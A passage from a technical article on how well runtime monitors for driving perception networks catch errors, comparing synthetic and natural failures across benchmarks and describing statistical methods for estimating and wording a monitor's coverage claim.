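| Unknown classes | 100% | 94% | 14% |
| Brightness factor 2 | 19.6% | 76% | 3% |
| Brightness factor 3 | 44.8% | 88% | 7% |
| Brightness factor 4 | 62.1% | 91% | 9% |

A detector that perfectly identifies unfamiliar images looks good on a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and unfamiliar images. In use, unfamiliar images may be rare, and most errors may occur on ordinary images, which the detector doesn't flag. The test would then overstate how well the detector catches errors because it contains too many unfamiliar images, and getting better at detecting those images can't correct this.

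Guérin and colleagues also tested six real monitors. Four use the classifier's final scores, including softmax confidence, the probability the network assigns to its own answer. The other two use internal activations. One measures the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the training data adjusted for how much those data vary in each direction. The other, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the activations of the training images and raises an alarm when a new image falls outside them.

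The ranking of the six monitors depended on the task. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors, but it did not stand out as much at catching unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) images. A car maker who chose a monitor by its out-of-distribution score could therefore pick one that misses more errors. For every monitor that needed a threshold, Guérin and colleagues chose the best one for each combination, using a score that balances missed detections against false alarms. A car can't reset its monitor for every new kind of image, so the monitors would probably do worse with one fixed threshold.

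They also improved Outside-the-Box modestly by changing which images are used to define safe activations. The usual procedure includes training images that the network misclassified, which for one of their networks numbered 127 out of 50,000. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of alarms that were correct.

The 2024 survey by Ferreira and colleagues reaches a similar view of the wider field, citing an earlier benchmark in which most monitors based on out-of-distribution detection raised many alarms when the network was correct and missed many of its errors. They still recommend testing each kind of unfamiliar input that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may detect errors well under one condition and poorly under another.

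### Pasted-in objects and real objects

Road-anomaly benchmarks come closer to a direct test because researchers have scored the same monitors on artificial and real objects. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) used a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, the street-scene dataset described earlier. The network has no class for a sofa or a dog, so it must mislabel every pixel of one. A monitor gives each pixel an anomaly score, which should be high on the unknown object and low elsewhere.

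Blum and colleagues made the synthetic part by pasting animals, furniture and other objects into Cityscapes photographs and adding artificial fog to some scenes. The real part, called Lost & Found, consists of photographs of road hazards taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes.

The main measure was average precision, which is high when the pixels with the highest anomaly scores belong to unknown objects. The method that did best on the pasted-in objects scored 62.1% on them and 4.3% on the real ones. Some of this drop is expected, because average precision also falls when the objects cover less of the image. Random alarms scored 2.5% on the pasted-in objects and 0.3% on the real ones, because the real objects covered about one-eighth the share of pixels.

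The false alarm rate at a fixed detection rate doesn't have this problem. Blum and colleagues also reported the share of ordinary pixels that each method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. They pasted in two further sets of objects from the web, one in March 2019 and one in June. These are the false alarm rates for seven of their methods:

| Method | Pasted-in objects | Pasted-in web objects, March | Pasted-in web objects, June | Real objects |
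|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 39.8% | 33.6% | 38.1% | 44.8% |
| Extra "unknown" class | 19.4% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 22.1% |
| Disagreement between repeated runs | 15.5% | 15.9% | 15.3% | 38.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 20.2% | 13.7% | 33.1% | 30.0% |
| Activation density, several layers combined | 13.4% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 24.4% |
| Activation density, lowest anomaly score of any layer | 17.4% | 9.3% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
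| Dirichlet network | 84.6% | 93.6% | 78.2% | 47.4% |

Nine of the ten methods had a higher false alarm rate on the real photographs than on the first pasted-in set, by 2.7 to 29.8 percentage points. The exception was the Dirichlet network, which is specially trained to separate unknown objects from ordinary uncertainty. The ten methods include three similar variants that the table leaves out.

This is some of the best evidence for overstatement, but the two sets differ in more than how the objects got into the picture. The real objects are usually very small, and the photographs show housing areas, industrial areas and large parking lots instead of typical Cityscapes streets. Blum and colleagues give both differences as reasons for the gap. They also chose a separate threshold for each set to reach 95% detection, so the table doesn't compare a monitor's detection rates at a single threshold.

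The two web sets allow a cleaner comparison because both use Cityscapes backgrounds and their objects cover a similar share of the pixels. For the June set, Blum and colleagues improved the pasting by adding motion blur, distance-dependent blur and glow effects, and changing how they matched the colours. Results hardly changed for methods that use softmax confidence or an extra class. But the false alarm rate rose from 9.3% to 47.1% for the method that takes the lowest anomaly score of any layer, and more than doubled for nearest-neighbour distance.

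The objects were also new in June, which could explain some of the increase. A better explanation is probably that the activation-based methods had been detecting traces of the pasting, such as colours that didn't match the scene. With better pasting, their false alarm rates came within about three percentage points of those on real objects. This match may be partly a coincidence, because the real scenes also differ in other ways, but it still suggests that a more careful synthetic test would have made the same monitors look much worse.

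Real test sets also differ widely from each other. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), another road-anomaly benchmark, compares its RoadAnomaly21 images with the real images in Fishyscapes. Unknown objects make up 13.8% of the pixels in RoadAnomaly21, where they can appear anywhere and may cover more than a third of the picture, and 0.23% in the Fishyscapes images. Random alarms would have an average precision of about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on Fishyscapes, so a monitor's average precision on one real set is not a reliable guide to its performance on another.

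Newer methods have nearly closed the gap in Fishyscapes. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 95.26% on pasted-in objects and 93.12% on real ones. Its false alarm rate was lower on real objects (0.06%) than on pasted-in ones (0.27%). RPL, an older method in the same comparison, had false alarm rates of 0.85% on pasted-in objects and 2.52% on real ones. A high score on synthetic failures therefore does not always overstate performance on real ones, and the size of the gap depends on the monitor.

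Despite this progress, a new monitor may not do equally well on real objects that nobody has photographed yet. Blum and colleagues released 100 real images for adjusting methods, so developers have had years to improve their monitors on objects of this kind. The supplier of a pedestrian monitor may have no similar set of natural failures.

### Ordinary errors, corruptions and unfamiliar kinds of known objects

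In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) scored monitors against the classifier's actual errors on ordinary test images, images with the 15 standard corruptions at five severities, and images from classes that the network didn't know. They also tested unfamiliar kinds of known objects, such as a species of ape that was missing from the training data of a classifier that has to recognise apes.

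For a pedestrian detector, the man in the wheelchair is such a case. Ferreira and colleagues call this a semantic shift. Their example is a detector trained in summer that later has to detect people in winter clothes. They point out that removing noise from the image or switching to a backup sensor doesn't solve this problem.

Jaeger and colleagues measured how well each monitor separates errors from correct outputs with the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen error looks more suspicious to the monitor than a randomly chosen correct output. A value of 50% is no better than guessing. These are the results for two monitors on a vision transformer, a modern type of image network:

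| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 90.3% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 87.3% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar kinds of known objects | 81.8% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-100 with unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs), ordinary | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| BREEDS, unfamiliar kinds of known objects | 78.2% | 63.4% |

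The Mahalanobis distance separates images of unknown classes very well, at 94.3%, but does only slightly better than guessing on unfamiliar kinds of known objects, at 57.6%. A developer who tested it only on images from another collection would greatly overestimate how well it detects errors like missing the man in the wheelchair.

On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, by contrast, both monitors separated errors from correct outputs slightly less well than on ordinary ones. The same was true of every CIFAR-10 monitor for which both scores are available. These AUROC scores support the claim that corrupted images make a monitor look too good if natural failures are mostly errors on unfamiliar kinds of objects, but not if they are mostly ordinary errors like those in the test set. The comparison with unfamiliar objects is weaker, however, because Jaeger and colleagues had to train a separate network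 for those CIFAR-100 images.

BREEDS avoids this weakness because the same network handled both the ordinary images and the unfamiliar kinds. The AUROC for softmax confidence fell from 94.3% on the ordinary images to 78.2% on the unfamiliar kinds. It also fell on medical images, from 98.1% to 78.6%, but rose slightly on wildlife photographs, from 86.5% to 89.0%, so a natural shift in unmodified images doesn't always make errors harder to detect.

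Jaeger and colleagues prefer another measure, which averages the error rate among the accepted images over all possible thresholds. Both a better monitor and a more accurate network lower this average. With softmax confidence on CIFAR-100, it was 1.4% on ordinary images, 6.9% on corrupted ones and 7.0% on unfamiliar kinds of known objects. The last two figures are close because the corrupted images caused more errors, but the monitor separated those errors from correct outputs better.

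None of the more elaborate monitors tested beat the simple softmax score across the whole range of conditions. Most of the monitors designed for unfamiliar images did best on images that differed greatly from the training data, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. A supplier could easily make such a monitor look better than a simple one by testing it on such images.

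### One threshold for ordinary and disturbed images

An AUROC score doesn't show whether the supplier's 97% is too high, because it measures how well a monitor separates errors from correct outputs within the test, without a fixed threshold. In a corruption test, both the errors and the correct outputs come from corrupted images. A car's monitor, however, has one threshold, which its developer normally sets using ordinary images.

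A simple invented model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a monitor's score on ordinary correct outputs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An error raises the mean by 1. A disturbance such as artificial fog raises it by 2, whether or not the network gets the image right. The developer sets the threshold at 1.645, so that the monitor raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary correct outputs:

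| Images | Correct outputs flagged | Failures caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 26% | 76% |
| Disturbed | 64% | 91% | 76% |

The monitor separates errors from correct outputs equally well in the synthetic and natural sets, yet it catches 91% of the synthetic failures and only 26% of the natural ones. The disturbance used to create the synthetic failures moves nearly every score towards the alarm threshold, including the scores of correct outputs.

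If the developer raised the threshold until only 5% of disturbed correct outputs caused an alarm, the monitor would catch 26% of the disturbed failures. The two detection rates would then match, but at different thresholds. The supplier's figure is misleading if it combines the 91% from disturbed images with the 5% false alarm rate from ordinary ones. To rule this out, the car maker should ask how often the monitor raises an alarm on disturbed images that the detector gets right.

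In the paper that introduced safety gain and availability cost, Guerin and colleagues report an experiment that comes close to an extreme version of this problem. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, changed the brightness of test images, and tested two monitors that look for unusual features. The monitor that used the classifier's own features caught 23% of the errors but also raised alarms on 23% of the correct outputs, so it detected errors no better than random alarms at the same rate. Both percentages can be calculated from the published safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

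The other monitor used features from a separate network that had learned to compress and reconstruct images. It caught 57% of the errors but raised alarms on 45% of the correct outputs. Its detection rate was higher mostly because it raised more alarms overall, including far more false ones, and only slightly because it was better at distinguishing errors from correct outputs. It was also much better at detecting the changes in brightness.

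### Why an ordinary scene may cause no alarm

Many monitors react to signals that a synthetic disturbance changes directly. Fog lowers contrast, noise alters the activations, and a pasted-in object may have unusual colours. But a detector can miss a man in a wheelchair in a clear daylight scene where all of these signals are normal. The monitor then has little to react to unless it uses a signal that depends on the error itself.

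Guerin and colleagues tested a pedestrian monitor in the CARLA simulator. One part of the monitor raised an alarm when contrast varied too little across the image. The other checked for bounding boxes that appeared suddenly or didn't fit with those in earlier frames. The tests added smoke, rain, sun flare, noise and other disturbances, several of which directly affect the contrast that the first part measured.

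Neither check would help much if the detector never found the man in the wheelchair in clear daylight. The image would have normal contrast, and no box would suddenly appear around him. The combination would therefore probably do better in this test than on misses in clear conditions, although Guerin and colleagues didn't report the two separately.

Softmax confidence depends more directly on the network's answer, but it can still miss confident errors. Blum and colleagues show an example in which a segmentation network labels a tiger as a person with high confidence. Any confidence threshold that catches such an error also flags the correct outputs with the same or lower confidence.

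Small differences among very confident answers can matter, but Jaeger and colleagues found that computers often round softmax scores so coarsely that these differences disappear. On CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the vision transformer's scores at the usual 32-bit precision. Using 64-bit precision reduced this to 2% and raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%. A more precise calculation may therefore reveal some errors that seem to leave the confidence score unchanged. Detecting an error with exactly the same confidence as a correct output would still require another signal, such as a second detector with different training data.

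### From wrong outputs to accidents

Another difficulty is that a wrong output in a driving test doesn't always cause an accident. Ferreira and colleagues describe simulator studies that run the same scenario with and without a monitor, so that researchers can count the accidents it prevents and the times it stops the car unnecessarily. In one study of aircraft taxiing, the monitors stopped the neural network every time it would have steered the aircraft off the runway.

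Running each scenario twice is a good way to measure a monitor's effect, but it doesn't make the failures natural. Ferreira and colleagues warn that simulators differ from the real world, where unexpected threats can appear. A monitor with a perfect result in the simulator may therefore have been tested only on the causes of failure that the researchers put there.

The same failures can also give different results depending on what is counted. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. Their monitor caught 76% of the detector's errors in individual frames and raised alarms on about 9% of the correct frames. But about eight of the runs ended in an accident without the monitor, and it prevented only half of those accidents. Because there were so few accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the share prevented runs from about 16% to 84%.

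The monitor also reduced the car's driving time by 80%, because any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. With a false alarm rate of 9% per frame, the car would get through 20 correct frames without stopping only about one time in six if false alarms were independent. False alarms tend to occur together, however, so some runs would have almost none and others would be almost impossible to complete.

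Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap for a drone that has to make an emergency landing. Their monitor rejected 80.5% of the unsafe landing zones the network proposed. But when they scored the zone the drone finally selected, the monitor removed only about 34% of the hazard. Rejecting a safe zone can be dangerous if the drone has no better place to land, so false alarms reduced safety as well as availability.

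In both experiments, the tests included many artificially disturbed images, and the more favorable score came from counting the network's errors one by one. Counting this way overstates performance separately from any effect of the disturbed images. Even if the pedestrian monitor caught synthetic and natural misses equally often, the 97% might not be the share of accidents it prevents. The car maker would also need to know whether the alarms come early enough and whether braking is safe when they do.

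### Synthetic failures that are harder to detect

Adversarial attacks are the clearest case of synthetic failures that can be harder to detect than natural ones. Guérin and colleagues describe such an attack as a change that makes a network fail with high confidence, and Ferreira and colleagues expect it to fool generic monitors. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can also keep its score low.

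In the invented model above, suppose an attack produces errors with a mean score of −1, below the mean for ordinary correct outputs. With the same threshold, the monitor would catch only 0.4% of these errors, compared with 26% of ordinary errors. A supplier who included many such attacks in the test would greatly understate the monitor's coverage of natural failures.

Not every attack has this effect. Some attacks stop at the first wrong answer, as the searches for edge cases do, and the resulting errors may be easy to detect. The car maker therefore can't tell from the attack's name alone whether the detection rate is too high or too low. Real attackers may also exist, and a security test should include their attacks even if they are too rare to affect the coverage figure.

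People can also make a set of failures too hard to detect by discarding the easy ones, as engineers probably did with the hand-planted software faults in the study by Andrews and colleagues.

### How general the overstatement is

The evidence that synthetic failures overstate performance is strongest for monitors that look for unfamiliar images or activations. These monitors can detect the large changes in images from other collections and in crudely pasted objects, but errors on ordinary scenes often involve no such changes. Even for these monitors, the newer results on Fishyscapes show that synthetic failures don't always overstate performance, at least when developers have real examples to work with.

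Compared with corrupted images, monitors that use softmax confidence separated errors from correct outputs better on ordinary images, but often worse on unfamiliar kinds of known objects. Whether a supplier's figure is too high or too low therefore depends on which natural failures the detector still has after release. If the developer has already fixed most of the easy errors, those left may be mainly errors made with high confidence, which this kind of monitor is least likely to catch.

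The evidence on simulated weather is only indirect. The driving tests described here have no matching set of natural failures, and the earlier comparisons of artificial and real fog measured networks' accuracy, not monitors' alarms. The studies of mutated networks didn't measure alarms either, so it's uncertain even whether tests on mutated networks would overstate or understate how well monitors detect natural failures.

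The supplier could fill part of this gap without waiting for accidents. The detector will probably miss some pedestrians in any large set of ordinary labelled street images that it wasn't trained on. The supplier could run the monitor on those images with the same threshold that gave the 97%. If the monitor caught only 60% of the misses, the car maker would have direct evidence that the supplier's figure was too high for at least one kind of natural failure.

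## Estimating real coverage from synthetic and natural failures together

If the released detector misses enough pedestrians in ordinary labelled images, those misses alone can support a coverage claim. When there are fewer natural failures, adding synthetic ones can sometimes make the estimate more precise.

### How many natural failures a claim needs

A monitor with coverage C catches n independent failures in a row with probability Cⁿ. If it does catch all n, the analyst can reject every value of C that makes this probability less than 5%. The lowest value left is the 95% lower bound:

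$$L = 0.05^{1/n}$$

A single miss raises the number of failures needed by more than half:

| Coverage claimed | Failures needed with no miss | Failures needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 97% | 99 | 157 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Even a very good monitor can fail such a test. One with a true coverage of 97% would catch 99 failures in a row only about 5% of the time, and one with 99.5% about 61% of the time. A supplier should therefore expect to prove a figure somewhat below the monitor's true coverage.

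The failures also have to be independent. If the detector misses one man for three seconds at ten frames a second, it produces 30 wrong frames, but the monitor will probably catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An analyst who counted each frame as a separate failure could claim 90% coverage from a single encounter. Counting the encounter as one failure is safer.

Analysts often use a normal approximation to calculate a confidence interval for coverage, adding and subtracting about twice the standard error. If the monitor misses none of the sampled failures, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval shrinks to exactly 100%. Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996), in *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*, examined this approximation for fault-tolerant computers, particularly those with high coverage. They also derived confidence regions that don't need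 it, for engineers who sample injected faults class by class. Only one of the three statistics they considered was practical to compute, and it often gave more cautious results than the other two.

### How the failures come to light

Suppose the supplier reviews every alarm from a year of driving, finds 600 cases in which the detector missed someone, and reports that the monitor caught 600 failures out of 600. Any monitor would score 100% by this method, because it counts only failures that triggered an alarm.

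Adding complaints and accident reports hardly improves the coverage estimate. If the monitor caught 600 of 1,000 failures, its true coverage is 60%. But if these reports reveal only 20 of the 400 failures it missed, the measured coverage is 600 out of 620, or 97%.

To avoid this bias, people can label a random sample of frames without knowing where the monitor raised an alarm. It takes less work to label every frame with an alarm and a random tenth of the rest. In a million frames with 100 failures and a 5% false alarm rate, the labellers would check about 50,000 frames with alarms and 95,000 without. If they find 60 failures in the frames with alarms and 4 in the others, each of the 4 stands for ten failures, so the estimated coverage is 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%.

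This saves about 85% of the labelling, but the estimate depends heavily on those four misses. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 10, which puts coverage between 37% and 85%. The supplier would have to label more of the frames without alarms to narrow this range.

An independent sensor can help find failures. A LiDAR on the test car might detect a person whom the camera network missed, and an engineer could then check the frame. But if the monitor also reads that LiDAR, the search tends to find the failures that the monitor catches, and much of the bias returns. Even a separate sensor has weak spots, so if it misses people in fog, the collection will contain too few fog failures.

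### Reweighting by the failure mix

A supplier with a few dozen natural failures could sort them by kind and use them only to estimate how common each kind is. The supplier would then measure the monitor's detection rate on synthetic failures of each kind and average those rates, weighting each by that kind's share of the natural failures. Arlat and colleagues mention a similar refinement for injected faults, based on the relative frequency of each fault class.

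In the earlier invented example, reweighting reduced the synthetic figure from 88% to 55%, close to the true 53%. If the shares used for reweighting come from 60 natural failures, the 55% estimate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, no matter how many synthetic failures there are. Running the monitor on the same 60 failures would give a direct estimate with a standard error of 6.4 points.

The reweighted figure is therefore more precise, but it is 2 points too high on average. The remaining gap is the error within kinds, and it could just as well be 20 points. The analyst could not detect it from the calculation, because they never check whether the monitor raised an alarm on a natural failure.

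*Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes the same limit for a related estimator. Weighting gives the right answer if the weights are correct and the two datasets differ only in their mix of inputs. If they differ in other ways too, the estimate is biased even with correct weights.

The weights must also be shares of failures, which are easy to confuse with shares of driving. Suppose 90% of a million frames come from daytime and 10% from night, and each group contains 50 failures. If the monitor catches 90% of the daytime failures and 40% of the night failures, its coverage is 65%. Weighting the two rates by driving time would incorrectly give 85%.

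Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, give a general formula for this mistake. They study a primary component and a checker that looks for its errors, as a monitor does. Let θ(x) be the probability that the primary fails in situation x, and c(x) the checker's coverage there. With averages taken over all situations in use, the true coverage is

$$C = \mathrm{E}[c(x)] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta(x),\, c(x)\big)}{\mathrm{E}[\theta(x)]}$$

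In the example, the first term is 85% and the second is −20 points, because the detector fails most often where the monitor is weakest. Popov and Strigini point out that the second term can have either sign, so the average weighted by driving time isn't a safe lower or upper bound.

Some test suites do not weight their cases by how often they occur in real use. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software, for adding up failures from non-critical, critical and abnormal test cases without explaining how the number of test cases of each type relates to how often they occur on real roads.

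### Correcting the synthetic rate with pairs

An analyst can correct the error within kinds by pairing natural failures with synthetic versions of them and comparing each pair. Suppose the detector missed a woman 25 metres away on a wet street. An engineer recreates the scene in a simulator, with the same distance, clothing and light, and runs the detector and monitor on it.

Let S be the monitor's detection rate on N further synthetic failures. For pair i, let yᵢ be 1 if the monitor catches the natural failure and 0 if it doesn't, and let yᵢ′ be the same for the counterpart. With n pairs, the corrected estimate is

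$$\hat{C} = S + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - y'_i)$$

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference when a machine-learning model's predictions take the place of the synthetic results. The average of the N synthetic results is precise but may be biased, and the average of the n differences between natural and synthetic results estimates that bias. The variance of the combined estimate is roughly the variance of the synthetic results divided by N plus the variance of the differences divided by n. When N is in the thousands, most of the variance comes from the differences.

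Here are two invented sets of synthetic failures, each with 60 pairs:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on 5,000 synthetic failures | 95% | 75% |
| Pairs caught in both forms | 41 | 41 |
| Pairs caught only in synthetic form | 15 | 3 |
| Pairs caught only in real form | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs caught in neither form | 3 | 15 |
| Corrected estimate | 72% | 72% |
| Standard error | 6.0 points | 3.4 points |

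In the first set, the monitor catches 42 of the real failures and 56 of their counterparts. The mean difference is −14/60, or −23 points, which lowers the estimate from 95% to 72%. The 60 real failures alone would give 70% with a standard error of 5.9 points, so the 5,000 synthetic failures add nothing to the precision.

In the second set, the monitor catches 42 real failures and 44 synthetic counterparts, and the results differ in only four pairs. Without synthetic failures, the supplier would need about 180 natural ones to reach the same precision. The second set is far more useful for estimating coverage, although the first has a higher detection rate. Synthetic failures improve the estimate only if the monitor tends to catch and miss the same cases in both real and synthetic form.

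Simply pooling the data would hide this. In the first set, the monitor caught 4,792 of all 5,060 failures, or 94.7%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) compared the corrected method with intervals that treat a model's predictions as real observations. In every application it reports, the uncorrected intervals failed to contain the true value.

### How much agreement is enough

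The analyst can also give the synthetic results less weight when they agree poorly with the real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this for driving tests with control variates, an older statistical technique that uses a cheap, correlated measurement to make an estimate more precise. If ρ is the correlation between real and synthetic results across pairs, and σ² is the variance of the real results, the best choice of weight gives

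$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{C}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a formula of this kind to show that when N is much larger than n, the number of real cases needed falls by a fraction of about ρ². The correlation ρ is 0.26 in the first set and 0.84 in the second, so the synthetic failures reduce the number of natural failures needed by about 7% in the first and 70% in the second.

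With few pairs, even the small saving is doubtful because the analyst has to estimate the best weight from the same data. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the weighted estimate can be worse than using real data alone. For normally distributed results, it is better only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.13 for 60 pairs. A monitor's alarms are yes-or-no results, so this threshold is only a rough guide for them.

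The problem with zero misses returns when coverage is very high. Suppose the monitor catches all 5,000 synthetic failures and both failures in each of the 60 pairs. The formula gives a standard error of zero, but the monitor could still miss up to 4.9% of natural failures while catching their synthetic counterparts. The lower bound is therefore about 95%, the same as 60 natural failures without a miss would give on their own.

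### Evidence from robot and driving tests

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the paired correction on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down in a set place. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a computer model of each from a single photograph. They scored each trial from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success.

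With 60 pairs and 700 additional simulations, the confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials. For a second control program, the correlation was 0.59 and the method needed just over 20% fewer.

For this second program, the object could start in any of four positions, one of them harder than the rest. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hard position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped. Much of the earlier agreement probably came from the simulator reproducing the broad difference between the hard position and the others. Synthetic and natural failures could likewise agree because, in both, the monitor detects fog failures more easily than confident errors in daylight. A supplier should therefore check the agreement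 within each kind of failure as well as overall.

For driving, Luo and colleagues get their pairs by replaying recorded drives in a simulator. They also train a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the scene, which can raise the correlation considerably. Pairs used to train this model can't also serve in the final estimate, so the gain in correlation has to outweigh the loss of those pairs. They add that estimating an average is only one part of validation, and that developers still need to test rare extremes and known failure modes.

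These experiments show that the correction can reduce the number of real tests needed, but none of them involved a monitor's alarms. How much it reduces that number depends on a correlation that the supplier would have to measure for its own monitor.

### Sampling conditions

The correction is valid only if the pairs and the larger synthetic set represent the same population. Ideally, the analyst draws a random sample of cases from the intended use, recreates all of them in the simulator, and picks a random subset for the real tests. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) follows this plan for robots. If engineers pair only the failures that are easy to rebuild, they may leave out the spray and glare that cause the largest differences.

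Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this condition. Their additional simulations used computer models from a different collection, because no large set of real objects with matching models existed. They removed models whose category or shape had no counterpart among the real objects, but their intervals still depend on the two collections being similar. A simple check is to compare the monitor's detection rate on the synthetic halves of the pairs with its rate on the larger set. In the first invented set, the rates are 93% and 95%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

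The supplier must also not adjust the simulator on the pairs it uses for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that predictions fitted to the same data make the interval too narrow, whereas poor predictions only fail to improve precision. If an engineer changes the density of the fog until the 60 pairs agree, the supplier needs new pairs for the estimate.

Coverage is measured only over failures, which makes pairing harder. The detector may miss a woman in the real street but find her in the synthetic version, leaving no synthetic failure to pair with the natural one. Dropping such cases would bias the estimate if those failures are unusually hard or easy for the monitor to catch. A sounder method is to pair randomly chosen scenes, whether or not the detector fails in them. The analyst applies the correction once to estimate how often the detector fails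 and again to estimate how often it fails with an alarm, then divides the second estimate by the first. This method needs many more real scenes when failures are rare.

Mutated networks don't fit this scheme well, because the failures that kill a mutant have no natural counterpart in the released detector. The supplier could instead compare synthetic and natural detection rates for earlier detectors. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) develops this idea for fully synthetic data, using the gaps between real and synthetic results on past tasks.

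The new detector must then be like a random draw from the same series as the earlier ones. Under that assumption, with 19 earlier detectors, the chance that its gap is larger than all of theirs is at most 1 in 20. Few suppliers will have that many detectors, and a new network design would make the assumption hard to defend.

### Misses and detections on synthetic failures

Synthetic failures can expose a weakness without any of these corrections. Suppose an engineer recreates a man in a wheelchair in clear daylight, the released detector misses him, and the monitor raises no alarm at the threshold it will use in the car. If the scene is realistic and could occur in the intended use, the supplier has good evidence of a real gap. This one undetected failure disproves a claim that the monitor catches every failure under the tested conditions, even if it caught the other 5,000. It doesn't show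 how much coverage is lost, because that depends on how often such scenes occur.

A detection proves much less, because the monitor may have reacted to something artificial that the natural version of the failure lacks. Even a detection for the right reason shows only that the monitor can catch that failure, not how often it will catch similar ones.

Popov and Strigini suggest using a standard set of injected faults as a minimum requirement, which fits this asymmetry. An assessor can reject any product that doesn't tolerate them, without treating the share tolerated as the product's coverage. If the supplier repairs the monitor after a miss, the assessor should test it on new cases of the same kind, because the repair may work only for the original image.

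Engineers can also use a synthetic miss to decide where to look for natural failures. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use tests that are easier to run to choose scenarios for the target system, and update the choice after each batch of results. They warn that failures in the easier tests often don't carry over. Their method still found up to twice as many failures in the target system as random sampling and other search methods. One of their tasks compares perception failures on KITTI, a collection of real driving images, with those on Virtual KITTI, its synthetic copy.

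The supplier shouldn't add failures from such a search to the random sample used to estimate coverage, because the search is designed to favour some scenarios.

### Wording a coverage claim

The supplier originally claimed that the monitor catches 97% of injected failures, without specifying which detector it was tested with. Popov and Strigini argue that a checker's coverage can't be defined without the component it checks. Suppose that retraining removes 40 of the 50 daytime failures in the day-and-night example. The car is safer, because failures without an alarm drop from 35 to 31 per million frames, but the monitor's coverage falls from 65% to 48%.

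A claim based on the 60 natural failures in the invented example might read:

> In daytime city driving with detector version 4.2, the monitor raised an alarm for 42 of 60 missed pedestrians. Labellers found these misses in a random sample of recorded frames without seeing the alarms, and each miss came from a separate encounter. Coverage under these conditions is at least 58%, with 95% confidence. The monitor also raised an alarm on 5% of the correct frames in the sample.

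The supplier can report the synthetic results beside this claim, with the detection rate for each kind of failure and a list of valid cases that the monitor missed. If the supplier uses these results to correct the estimate, it should report the number of pairs, how it chose them and how often the two halves of a pair disagreed.

A lower bound of 58% is just below the 60% required for the lowest grade of diagnostic coverage. With 80 natural failures and the same detection rate, the supplier would have 56 detections and could claim 60%. With either sample, the car maker could not use 97% in its safety case.
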